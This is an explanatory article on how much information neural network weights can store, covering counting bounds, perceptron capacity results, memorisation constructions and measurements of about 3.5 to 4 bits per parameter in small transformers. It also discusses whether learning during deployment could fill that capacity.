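# How much information neural network weights can store, and whether learning in deployment could exhaust it

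## Bits, parameters and what it means for a model to store something

The storage capacity of a neural network is the amount of information that training can put into its weights. A weight, or parameter, is one of the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Large language models have billions of them. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, gives a count of 816 billion for Muse Spark Open, a model whose weights Meta has published. Training an ordinary model changes the values of its parameters but not how many there are. Everything the model learns from its training text, from grammar to poets' birthplaces, has to fit into this fixed set of parameters, so there is a limit to how much it can hold, which researchers estimate in bits.

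### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and come from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Before training, the weights are random numbers, so these probabilities are useless. Training runs the model on a large body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

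After enough repetitions, the weights hold regularities of the language and some of the text itself. Nobody assigns a fact to a particular weight. Each update changes many weights at once, and each weight affects many predictions, so new training can damage what earlier training stored.

### Bits, entropy and codelength

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a prize is in one of eight equally likely boxes, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will find it, so its location carries 3 bits. More generally, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of a half, ten bits for one in 1,024, and zero for a certain outcome. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits per outcome, weighted by probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has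 about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict.

Entropy also sets the length of the best possible code. A language model assigns each token of a text x a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives p(x), the probability of the whole text. The codelength of x under the model is −log₂ p(x) bits, and arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can encode the text in that many bits plus a negligible overhead. Next-token training lowers exactly this codelength, which engineers usually report per token and in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

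In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a network of 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. A code that treated all tokens as equally likely would need log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits per token. The trained network's predictions reduced this to an average of about 4.7 bits (3.28 nats) on text outside its training set.

### Memorised bits

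A short codelength does not by itself reveal that a model has stored a text, since some texts are easy to predict. The measurement therefore needs a reference. Tan and colleagues take theirs from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, and define the memorised bits of a text x as

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − codelength of x)

Here Q is the source distribution, which gives the probability that the process behind the text produces each possible text. A model with no information specific to a text x needs, on average, at least −log₂ Q(x) bits to encode it. If a model needs fewer, the difference counts as memorised.

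The clearest case of storage is a sequence of random tokens. Suppose a computer picks 64 tokens independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so the sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Grammar, general knowledge and other sequences don't help predict it, so if a trained model encodes it in 100 bits, the other 604 must be in its weights. A model not trained on the sequence could save k or more bits by luck, but the probability is at most one in 2ᵏ, which is one in 1,024 for ten bits and negligible for 604.

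The formula sets the stored amount to zero when a model does worse than the reference. This can happen on random tokens because a model trained on ordinary text strongly favours ordinary text. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, needed 1,068 bits to encode an average sequence of random tokens, 364 more than a reference that assumes nothing about the sequence. The formula counts this as nothing stored rather than a negative amount. Further training can therefore shorten the codelength by 364 bits before the count rises above zero, so the measure can miss partial learning.

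Adding up m(x) over all the examples in a training set gives the total that the model has memorised. As the set grows, this total rises at first, then levels off or falls. Its highest value over all dataset sizes is the model's capacity, and dividing that by the number of trainable parameters gives bits per parameter.

### Memorising and generalising

The codelength of a sentence of natural text may be shorter because the model has stored that sentence, because it has learned regularities that would help just as much with an unseen one, or both. Morris and colleagues call the first unintended memorisation, which is information about a specific dataset, and the second generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the dataset.

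A model may answer 347 + 589 with 936 because that sum was in its training text. But a model that has learned to add column by column and carry the ones will also give 936 a probability close to 1, whether or not the sum was there. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries of up to 11 bits each, while a procedure that computes them all fits in a few lines of code. The formula handles this case correctly as long as Q includes the rules of arithmetic. Q then gives the correct answer a probability of 1 given the question, so −log₂ Q is zero, and a model that answers with certainty has memorised zero bits of the answer.

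In one experiment, Tan and colleagues added the question "What is the code of user80400?" to the training data, with the answer 49. They picked the two digits at random, so no rule predicts them, and the reference is 6.6 bits. If a model needs fewer bits to encode the answer, it must have stored the difference.

Most text lies between a sum and a random code, and no one knows Q for English prose. Researchers can work around this by comparing texts from the training set with similar texts outside it. Savings on the outside texts come from generalisation, and any extra savings on the training texts suggest storage. Tan and colleagues made this comparison for a model fine-tuned on 2,000 three-digit additions and found extra savings of about 215 bits for the whole set, or roughly a tenth of a bit per sum. The model had improved at addition while storing almost nothing about the individual examples.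 A model can therefore process a great deal of text and use little of its capacity, provided the text follows rules that the model has learned.

### File size, capacity and content

"How much a model stores" can mean three different quantities. The first is the size of the weight file, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each. In bfloat16, a common number format, each parameter takes 16 bits, so the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model fill about 1.6 terabytes. This size is an upper limit on the information the weights can hold, but it doesn't measure what the model has learned, because the file is just as large before training, when the weights are random and contain no information about any text.

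Capacity is how much information training can store in those numbers, and it is much smaller. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, estimate it at 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. For 816 billion parameters that would be 200 to 400 gigabytes, though this is a long extrapolation, since the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion. Capacity also doesn't simply follow file size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models could still store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after each weight was rounded to 8 bits, half the width of bfloat16. Tan and colleagues measured 14 to 34% less capacity in the same networks after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, so a capacity figure depends on both the network and how it was trained.

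A model can hold any amount of information from none up to its capacity, depending on how much there was to learn and how long it was trained. Marek and colleagues note that training that makes the best use of computing power needs only 7 to 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may train it on as many as 60,000 per parameter. They argue that these small, long-trained models come close to their capacity. Two weight files of equal size may therefore differ greatly in spare capacity, the part of a model's capacity that new information can use without displacing old.

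### Where a deployed model keeps new information

A model in use receives information that was not in its training text, such as a user's name, a company's internal rules or yesterday's news. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for learning after training, distinguishes three places where this information can be stored.

The nearest is the context window, the text the model processes at one time, which includes the conversation and any documents the user has supplied. Writing to it takes almost no effort, but it has a hard length limit, models use some parts of a very long context better than others, and its contents are lost when the session ends.

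An outside store, such as a database or a folder of notes, lasts longer. Software around the model saves text there and copies pieces back into the context when they seem relevant. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that improve in this way while their weights stay frozen. After each task they receive feedback, which can be as little as one bit for success or failure, and a memory system saves the lessons for later tasks. An outside store can grow as long as someone pays for disks, but the model benefits only from the text that the software retrieves.

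The weights are the third place to store information. Hou and colleagues rate them highest for stable recall, because nothing has to be looked up, but also rate them the hardest to change.

Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a company trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. The company may collect users' feedback and train a new version on it, but it does so separately and tests the result again. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier conversation, it is reading from storage outside the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user praising an answer, which has no effect on the weights. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also says that use leaves the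 weights of all frontier models unchanged.

Deployment-time learning, which means updating a model's weights from the text and feedback it receives while in use, would change this. The Oxford initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months it differs from the assistant that evaluators tested. Partial versions exist in research. Hou and colleagues describe test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters while it reads a long input. Google's Titans design, which Transformer covers, combines a large core whose weights stay fixed with a small module that updates its own weights as it runs.

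### Forgetting, interference and exhaustion

Forgetting is any drop in performance on older material when training continues on new material, whatever its cause. Marek and colleagues study it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This suggests that forgetting can be prevented by keeping those outputs the same, since performance on the earlier data would then stay the same too.

Interference is forgetting caused by how an update changes shared parameters, and it can happen while the model still has plenty of unused capacity. Exhaustion is forgetting that no training method could avoid, because the old and new information together exceed the model's capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports interference in small networks trained on a rare task at long intervals. Each time, the network learned some of the rare task, and updates for the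 common tasks then erased it.

Suppose a model can store 7,040 bits, enough for ten random sequences of 704 bits each. If it holds five and training on a sixth destroys the first, the cause is interference, because a better method could have kept all six. If it already holds ten, it can store an eleventh only by losing 704 bits, however careful the training.

In real models, lack of room and interference are harder to tell apart. One useful check is to train a model of the same size on old and new material together. If it does well on both, there was room, and the earlier loss was interference. Marek and colleagues ran a similar check on a network of 2 million parameters that learned four simple tasks in a row. Under plain training, each new task ruined performance on the earlier ones, but mixing in old-style examples that the network had itself generated preserved performance on them all.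 A poor result proves less, because some untried method might still succeed. Larger models have more room, and Huang and colleagues found that they also suffer less interference, so a model with little room may be damaged by its updates well before it is full.

If a model kept learning from everything it processed in deployment, could its weights fill up, so that it could store each new piece of information only by losing an old one? Or would interference destroy its earlier knowledge long before the weights were full?

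## Mathematical limits on how much a network can store

### The counting bound

Weights can fill up, because a file of finite size has finitely many possible contents. A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings, so it can compute at most 2^(bP) different functions. Suppose someone stores one of M equally likely datasets in the weights and later tries to recover it from the network's answers. Datasets that produce the same weights can't be told apart, so each needs its own setting to be recoverable. M is therefore at most 2^(bP), and the dataset's information content, log₂ M bits, is at most bP bits.

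The same limit applies to a network that only partly remembers its data. Someone could transmit the training data by sending the weight file first and then the data, compressed with the model's predictions. This takes bP bits plus the codelength of the compressed data, and the total can't average less than the entropy of the source. So the codelength can't fall below the entropy by more than bP bits on average, whatever the architecture or training method. A million 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes.

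No network quite reaches this bound, because different weight settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, which take up 16 million bits at 16 bits each. Its neurons can be arranged in 1,000! orders, which reduces the layer's capacity by log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. That reduction is far too small to explain why trained transformers store only a few bits in each 16-bit weight.

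If the weights can be any real numbers, b is infinite and counting the settings gives no limit, but a simple network still has one.

### Cover's count for a single layer

A perceptron is a network with one layer and one output. It takes P numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. There are 2^N ways to label N inputs with +1 and −1. Cover (1964, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*) calculated how many of these labellings a perceptron can produce with a suitable choice of weights.

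L(N, P) is the number of ways a perceptron with P weights can label N points. The formula for it assumes only that the points are in general position, meaning that no P of them are linearly dependent, which is practically always true of random points. Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time.

The perceptron's two answers lie on either side of a flat boundary through the origin. Take any labelling of the first N points that the perceptron can produce, and add a new point. If the boundary can pass exactly through the new point and still separate the old ones correctly, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If it can't, the old labels force the new point's label, and the old labelling gives rise to only one. Making the boundary pass through a given point removes one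 degree of freedom, so L(N, P − 1) of the old labellings count twice. Hence

L(N + 1, P) = L(N, P) + L(N, P − 1)

A single point can have either label, so L(1, P) = 2 whenever there is at least one weight. Applying the rule repeatedly adds up neighbouring terms in the same way as Pascal's triangle, with the result

L(N, P) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, P−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

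With two weights and four points, this comes to 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. To check this on paper, one can draw four points around the origin and a line through the origin, with one side marked +1. As the line makes a full turn, it crosses each point twice, and each crossing changes one label, so the line produces 8 labellings.

A perceptron can produce every labelling as long as there are no more points than weights. When there are twice as many points as weights (N = 2P), it can produce exactly half of them. The sum then covers the first P of the 2P binomial coefficients C(2P−1, k), which add up to half the total because the coefficients are symmetric. For large networks, the fraction falls abruptly around N = 2P. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can produce about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, half of those of 2,000 and 1.5% of those of 2,100.

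Each random label carries one bit, so a perceptron with P weights that reproduces 2P labels stores 2 bits per weight. Cover reached the same figure by adding random patterns until the perceptron could no longer fit them. The number it can fit has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses before the Pth tail, up to an offset of one toss, and averages about 2P. This agreed with experiments colleagues had already run. The result also applies to curved boundaries, such as circles and polynomial curves, as long as the boundary's formula is linear in its P parameters.

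A perceptron's capacity is exhausted when no setting of its weights fits both the labels it has learned and the new ones it has to learn. If a perceptron with 1,000 weights has learned 1,900 random labels and has to learn 200 more, almost certainly no setting fits all 2,100, so it will get some wrong however it is trained.

Cover also asked how many random labels a perceptron must fit before they determine the label of a new point. In the example with four points, the four labels leave a fifth point's label undetermined in 2 of the 8 cases. For large P, the labels of nearly all new points are undetermined until N reaches 2P, and half are still undetermined at N = 3P. A perceptron can therefore store random labels almost to its full capacity while the labels of almost all new points remain undetermined.

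### Gardner's calculation and one-bit weights

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner found the same capacity by a different method in 1988. She considered all weight vectors of a given length, which form the surface of a sphere. Each labelled pattern rules out the half of the sphere where the weights give the wrong answer. Gardner calculated the typical size of the region that remains, and took the capacity to be the number of patterns at which that region vanishes. She used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that gives precise predictions but doesn't prove them.

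This approach can also handle a margin. Suppose that the weighted sum has to be on the correct side of zero by at least κ, on a scale where the sum for a random pattern is typically about 1. The number of random patterns per weight is then at most

α(κ) = 1 / E[max(0, z + κ)²]

where z is a standard normal random variable and E denotes the average. With no margin the average is 1/2, so α is 2, in agreement with Cover. With κ = 1 it drops to about 0.52. The network pays for robustness in capacity, since a margin lets it tolerate small errors in its weights. As Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes, mathematicians have proved the formula for every κ of zero or more.

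Cover's argument relies on tilting the boundary by tiny amounts, so it doesn't work when every weight has to be +1 or −1. Such a weight holds one bit, so the counting bound allows at most one random label per weight. In 1989 the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted a lower limit of about 0.833 labels per weight, beyond which no setting of the weights fits a typical dataset. The average number of fitting settings doesn't reveal this lower limit. There are 2^P settings and each fits N random labels with probability 2^(−N), so the average is 2^(P−N), which stays above 1 until N reaches P. Huang explains that a few unusual datasets with enormous numbers of fitting settings dominate this average, while a typical dataset has exponentially fewer.

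The prediction was not proved until 2026. In 1998, Kim and Roche proved only that the capacity stays some fixed distance away from both 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that the capacity is at least as high as predicted, and Huang showed that it is no higher, but each proof assumed an inequality supported only by ordinary numerical evidence. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both inequalities using interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values. The capacity is therefore between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (2026) lists the prediction as established.

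Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, recover Krauth and Mézard's expression by another method. They also match their general formula to one in an OpenAI preprint of September 2026. The preprint also covers softer constraints than simply right or wrong.

So in a single-layer network, a one-bit weight stores 0.83 bits of random labels and a weight of unlimited precision stores 2, a difference of only 1.17 bits. In theory, extra precision adds far more capacity in a deep network.

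### Memorising N examples with about √N parameters

Adding a second layer doesn't much change how many labels a network can store per weight. In 1988, Eric Baum showed that a two-layer network of threshold neurons can fit any binary labels on N points in d dimensions with N/d neurons, rounded up, if the points are in general position (described in Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020, *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*). Each neuron has about d weights, so the network has roughly N weights, or one label per weight.

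Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a deep network needs only about √N parameters to memorise N labelled points, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million points, this would mean thousands of parameters rather than hundreds of thousands. Their networks are 12 neurons wide and about √N layers deep, and use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

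The construction has three stages:

1. The opening layers project every point onto a line, scaled so that any two points are at least 2 apart. Each point can then be identified by a whole number.
2. The network divides the line into about √N intervals with about √N points in each. For every interval the weights contain two very long whole numbers. One is made by writing the positions of the interval's points one after another in binary, and the other by doing the same with their labels. When an input arrives, the network fetches the two numbers for its interval.
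3. The remaining layers read these numbers a block of digits at a time. They compare each stored position with the input, and when one matches, they output the label from the corresponding place in the other number.

The last stage depends on extracting bits from a number. A few ReLU neurons can compute a triangle-shaped function that stretches the number and folds it back into its original range. Each application makes the next binary digit readable, so a deep enough network can read a very long number digit by digit.

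The counting bound still holds for this construction. It fits more than a few labels into each weight, and so needs fewer weights, only by using many more bits per weight. A million points with binary labels have 2^1,000,000 possible labellings, and the network needs a different setting of its weights for each, which takes a million bits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the construction uses 1,000 intervals and stores each interval's 1,000 labels in one 1,000-bit weight, which also totals a million bits.

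Vardi and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. A network with P parameters of b bits each can produce all labellings of at most about bP + P log P points, where the second term accounts for the choice of which neurons to connect. To memorise N points with N^(1−ε) parameters, where ε is between 0 and 1/2, each parameter must have about N^ε bits, and a version of their construction achieves this up to logarithmic factors. An older theorem limits a ReLU network with P real-valued parameters to about P² points, so even with unlimited precision, N points need at least about √N parameters, and ε can't exceed 1/2.

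The points also have to be reasonably far apart. Vardi and colleagues note that without this condition, a network of any depth needs at least about N/2 parameters to memorise every possible set of N points.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024). A transformer processes each token with feed-forward layers and combines information from different tokens with self-attention. They showed that a transformer needs about √N parameters to memorize N sequences of n tokens, with one label to predict at the end of each, and that about √N parameters are enough.

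In their construction, a feed-forward network turns each token into a number, and a single self-attention layer averages these numbers. They choose the numbers so that different sequences get different averages. Further feed-forward layers then use each average as an identifier to look up the sequence's label, as in the construction by Vardi and colleagues. The length of the sequences hardly affects the number of parameters needed, because the same weights process every token. Each of the √N parameters again has about √N bits, for a total of about N bits.

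If the transformer has to learn a label at every position, there are nN labels, and the construction needs about √(nN) parameters of √(nN) bits each. This case is closer to ordinary language-model training, in which the model makes a prediction at every token. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that no transformer can do this with substantially fewer parameters if its attention picks only the highest-scoring tokens, but they leave the question open for the softmax attention that real models use.

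Experiments on trained transformers have mostly found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) calls this linear scaling substantially worse than theory allows, though it also reports that the necessary width grows with the logarithm of the number of facts. The comparison with theory is correct in terms of parameter counts. But at a fixed precision, such as 16 bits per weight, the counting bound rules out better than linear scaling for random labels in a given architecture. A square-root law needs more bits per weight as the dataset grows.

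### Networks as associative memories

An associative memory stores key-value pairs, such as "capital of France" and "Paris", and returns the value when given the key. It spreads each fact over many numbers, whereas the √N constructions pack many facts into each number.

In the simplest version, every key k and every value v is a vector of d numbers, and the memory is a single matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_Nk_Nᵀ

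Each term is a d × d table whose entry in row r and column c is the rth number of the value times the cth number of the key. Adding the terms makes each of the d² weights a sum of N products, one from each fact.

The memory looks up a fact by multiplying W by the fact's key. If the keys are random vectors of length 1, the result is the correct value plus a little of every other value, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with dot products of about 1/√d. The memory then picks the candidate value whose dot product with the result is largest. For the correct value, this dot product is about 1. For a wrong value, it is the sum of about N terms of random sign, each roughly 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d in size, which typically comes to about √N/d. The memory therefore picks the correct value as long as N is well below d², the number of weights in W. This means the number of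 facts can grow in proportion to the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor for the chance that one of many wrong candidates has an unusually large dot product.

With d = 1,000, for example, the matrix has a million weights. If it stores 10,000 facts, wrong candidates typically score about 0.1 and the highest-scoring one about 0.4, so recall is reliable. If each fact picks out one of 10,000 values, it carries 13.3 bits, so the matrix stores 133,000 bits in total, or 0.13 bits per weight. Adding facts together is a crude way to use the weights, but the amount stored grows linearly with the number of weights, and the weights don't need to be unusually precise.

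Nichani and colleagues, in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), treat the weights of a transformer's self-attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories. According to Basareh and colleagues' summary of the theorems, a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in an invented set if the number of parameters in either its self-attention or its feed-forward part grows in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. This matches the linear scaling in experiments more closely than the √N results do. The theorems assume that the vectors representing tokens are random and fixed, whereas training a real language model also adjusts these vectors, which gives the model another place to store information.

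Basareh and colleagues cite work on modern Hopfield networks, associative memories that can retrieve a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension d. These networks keep every pattern as a separate vector, so N patterns take up N × d numbers. Their apparent advantage therefore depends on memory that grows with each stored pattern, whereas a deployed model has a fixed number of weights.

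### Why suitable weights may be out of reach

All of these capacity results concern whether suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them. For Cover's perceptron, a standard training procedure finds correct weights in a finite number of steps whenever they exist. Finding them is much harder when each weight must be +1 or −1. The settings that fit the data may be isolated, so that changing a few weights never leads from one to another. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) cites a proof that stable algorithms, whose answers change little when the data change slightly, can't reliably find isolated settings. The capacity of 0.833 is therefore an upper limit for any training method, and a practical one may fall well short of it.

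For deep networks, Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent, the method that trains practically all modern networks, can find weights that memorise n examples with far fewer than n parameters. Their construction computes the long numbers used as weights directly from the data. For larger networks, Bubeck and colleagues give a training procedure that provably memorises n examples approximately in a two-layer ReLU network. The number of neurons grows in proportion to n/d, as in Baum's result, with extra neurons needed for greater accuracy.

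Rounding is another obstacle. If one weight holds 1,000 labels in 1,000 binary digits, converting it to bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant digits, would destroy at least 992 of them. Every intermediate result would also need the long format. Allen-Zhu and Li's rounding test showed that trained language models are much less sensitive to rounding, so the way gradient training stores facts evidently doesn't depend on very long strings of digits.

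## Measuring capacity with random sequences

The theorems allow a wide range of capacities for a real language model, and none of them gives the amount of information that ordinary training stores in a transformer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this amount in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on larger and larger sets of random tokens until the networks could store no more. Their estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

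### Why random tokens

Random tokens follow no rule that a network could learn, so it can encode them in fewer bits only by storing information about them. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carries 704 bits.

Tan and colleagues used the same kind of sequence and checked this on 1,024 that they had kept out of training. Measured memorisation of these stayed below a quarter of a bit per sequence in every run.

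A finite set of random data contains accidental patterns. *Memory 1* (Liu, 2026), a study of single-layer networks trained on random labels, compares them to 100 tosses of a fair coin that happen to give 52 heads. A network that assigns heads a slightly higher probability than tails saves about a tenth of a bit in encoding these tosses. This bias would not help it predict other tosses, so the saving comes from information about this dataset and rightly counts as memorised.

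Networks can also get better at memorising in general. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, and after 40,000 steps replaced them all with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance at once, then rose much faster than it had the first time, so the networks had learned something reusable from random data. In one-layer networks, the researchers traced part of the effect to the attention heads, which learn to pass on a usable signal of which sequence the network is reading, while the feed-forward layers store the content. Getting better at memorising only speeds up storage and doesn't shorten the codelength of a sequence the network has never seen, so the count of memorised bits is still valid.

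### Finding the plateau

The measurement has five steps:

1. Draw N random sequences, which together carry 704 × N bits.
2. Train a new network on them for long enough that its memorised bits have almost stopped rising.
3. Compute the codelength of the whole set under the trained network and subtract it from 704 × N. The difference is the total number of memorised bits.
4. Repeat with a larger N and a fresh network of the same shape.
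5. Take the highest total over all values of N as the capacity, and divide it by the number of parameters.

One of the networks had two layers, 235,000 parameters and a capacity of about 927,000 bits. A thousand sequences carry 704,000 bits, which a network like this can store in full. Two thousand carry 1.4 million bits, of which it can store about two-thirds. With 10,000 sequences, it can store an average of only 93 of the 704 bits in each. The total stored therefore rises in a straight line with N until the network reaches capacity, then stays flat.

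The flat part is needed to measure capacity, because a network that has memorised its whole training set might have had room for ten times as much. If doubling the data doesn't change the total memorised, the limit comes from the network or the way it was trained.

Morris and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The networks had 1 to 8 layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each was trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences. They repeated the training five times for every combination of network and dataset size, with different starting weights and random sequences each time.

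All the networks showed the plateau, and its height grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues also tested their estimate by using it to predict how much a two-layer network would store when they changed the sequence length or vocabulary size instead of N. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average, which suggests that the limit is a number of bits, not a number of sequences or tokens.

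They presented the revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 under the title *How much can language models memorize?* It still gives about 3.6 bits per parameter, and Tan and colleagues cite it for the million training steps and the higher figure in 32-bit precision, so the main results seem unchanged.

### How much the shape of the network matters

Capacity varies a fair amount around the average. Morris and colleagues measured 16 combinations of depth and width, each in bfloat16 and in float32, which uses 32 bits per weight. Half of them are shown here, with capacity in bits per parameter.

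| Layers | Width | Parameters | bfloat16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,000 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 2.87 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 64 | 235,000 | 3.94 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.12 million | 3.66 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 32 | 119,000 | 3.37 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 64 | 535,000 | 3.19 | 3.83 |

In bfloat16, the best of these networks stores over a third more per parameter than the worst. The two lowest figures come from networks with extreme shapes, one with a single wide layer and one with eight very narrow layers. Capacity per parameter doesn't steadily rise or fall with total size, which gives some support for applying the average to larger models, but a particular design could easily differ from that average by half a bit per parameter.

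In *Memory 2*, Liu found a case where capacity doesn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If only the hidden layers of a three-layer feed-forward network are widened and the input size stays fixed, capacity grows with the width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. Liu suspects that capacity would again be proportional to the number of parameters if the input grew too. Developers of transformers normally widen all parts together, which may be one reason why capacity is proportional to the number of parameters in their networks.

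### What doubling the precision adds

Going from bfloat16 to float32 added 16 bits to each weight but raised the average capacity by only about a third of a bit, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The two formats cover practically the same range of magnitudes, so the additional bits only record each weight more precisely. Training evidently stores little information in that extra precision. Even the small gain may come partly from more exact arithmetic during training, since bfloat16 can round very small updates away.

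Allen-Zhu and Li's rounding test also suggests that extra precision adds little capacity. Switching a deployed model from 16-bit to 32-bit weights would double its file size and increase its capacity by about 9%, so a substantial increase requires more parameters.

### Earlier and later measurements

Researchers at Google had already tried the approach on recurrent networks, the main design for language before transformers. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, fed a network a random string of bits and asked it, a few time steps later, for a random label of 0 or 1. If it gets a fraction p of b labels right, the stored information is

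b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A network that gets all of 600 labels right has stored 600 bits, while one that gets 90% of 1,000 right has stored only 531. Too large a dataset can therefore lower the measured capacity, so Collins and colleagues had an automatic tuner choose the dataset size, b, along with the learning rate and other settings. The tuner ran more than a thousand training runs for each network size.

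Across six recurrent designs and several orders of magnitude in size, the networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. Before this experiment it wasn't clear that capacity would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Using ReLU neurons lowered the figure to about 3.5 bits per parameter.

In 2026, Tan and colleagues repeated Morris and colleagues' measurement on a network with 2.2 million parameters in float32. They got 3.95 bits per parameter (±0.16 across seeds), which agrees with the earlier 3.83. Their network had already been trained on Wikipedia, whereas Morris and colleagues started from random weights, so earlier training on text doesn't seem to prevent a network from filling its capacity with random sequences when all its weights can change. The measurement counts only the random sequences, though, so it can't show how much of the Wikipedia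 text the network retained.

### Why other tasks give lower figures

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured capacity for a study of when small networks memorise and when they generalise. They trained two-layer transformers to attach random labels to four-token inputs, and found that the networks stored only 0.785 bits per parameter.

Their training counts only one prediction per example, the label at the end, which is worth about 7 bits with a vocabulary of around 100 tokens. To produce the label, the network has to tell the input apart from all the others, but the information it stores to do this isn't counted. In a random sequence of 64 tokens, the first few tokens are enough to identify the sequence, and the network can use that identification for all the remaining predictions, each worth 11 bits. Nguyen and colleagues found that attention identifies the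 sequence and the feed-forward layers store its content, which is consistent with this account.

It can't be the whole explanation, because other networks with a single random label per input did better. Collins and colleagues reached 5 bits per parameter, and Liu measured 2.4 in a two-layer feed-forward network and 1 in a linear one. Liu also found that the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, changes the measured capacity. Tuning matters too. Collins and colleagues searched over training settings for every network, while Song and Ye used one fixed training procedure, which was enough for their comparison.

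Nguyen and colleagues also found low figures, about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer networks and 1 for networks with 12 layers, although every position in their sequences counts. The difference here is that they showed some sequences far more often than others, with frequency inversely proportional to rank, roughly as for words in natural language. The most common of the 100,000 sequences appeared millions of times, but the rarest appeared only about 40 times in the training of the 12-layer networks. The amount memorised was also still rising slowly when training ended. Their counting method is rougher too. It counts a sequence as a full 100 bits once the network predicts 90% of it correctly, though that accuracy corresponds to 53 bits by the formula of Collins and colleagues, and it counts sequences below the threshold as nothing.

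Capacity in bits per parameter thus depends on the network, the task and the training. Two groups have measured between 3.5 and 4 bits per parameter in ordinary small transformers trained on long random sequences repeated many times. With fewer repetitions or a less favourable task, capacity can fall below 1 bit per parameter for the same number of weights.

### Whether training reaches the limit

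Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because gradient training may not find the weights that store the most information. Collins and colleagues also treat theirs as a lower bound, since even after thousands of tuning runs they can't claim to have trained any network perfectly.

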